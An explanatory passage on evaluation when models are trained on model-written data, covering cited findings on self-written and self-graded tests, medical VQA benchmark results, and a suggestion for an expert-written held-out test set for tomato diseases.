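Studies of text have found related effects. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, found that model-written versions of two reading tests were often valid but easier for models than the originals. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found that a model tends to score too well on tests it wrote, mainly in translation. The advantage was largest when the model also graded the answers, and it was large enough that each model ranked itself first. A student that has copied its teacher's style might gain some of this advantage, though these studies didn't test students.

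Outside benchmarks avoid having the same teacher write both the training and test data, and the gains on them can be modest. *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (2025) trained medical models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on model-written questions and tested them on six existing benchmarks. The smaller model averaged 55.9%, compared with 49.1% for a general Qwen2.5-VL model of the same size. The larger one averaged 58.2%, compared with 53.5%.

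A team working on tomato diseases may not find an outside benchmark that covers them. It could instead have the pathologist write the 400 test questions as well as answer them, so that the test includes what growers need to know. If the team keeps the test photographs out of training, it can score every later student model on the same answers without taking more of the pathologist's time.
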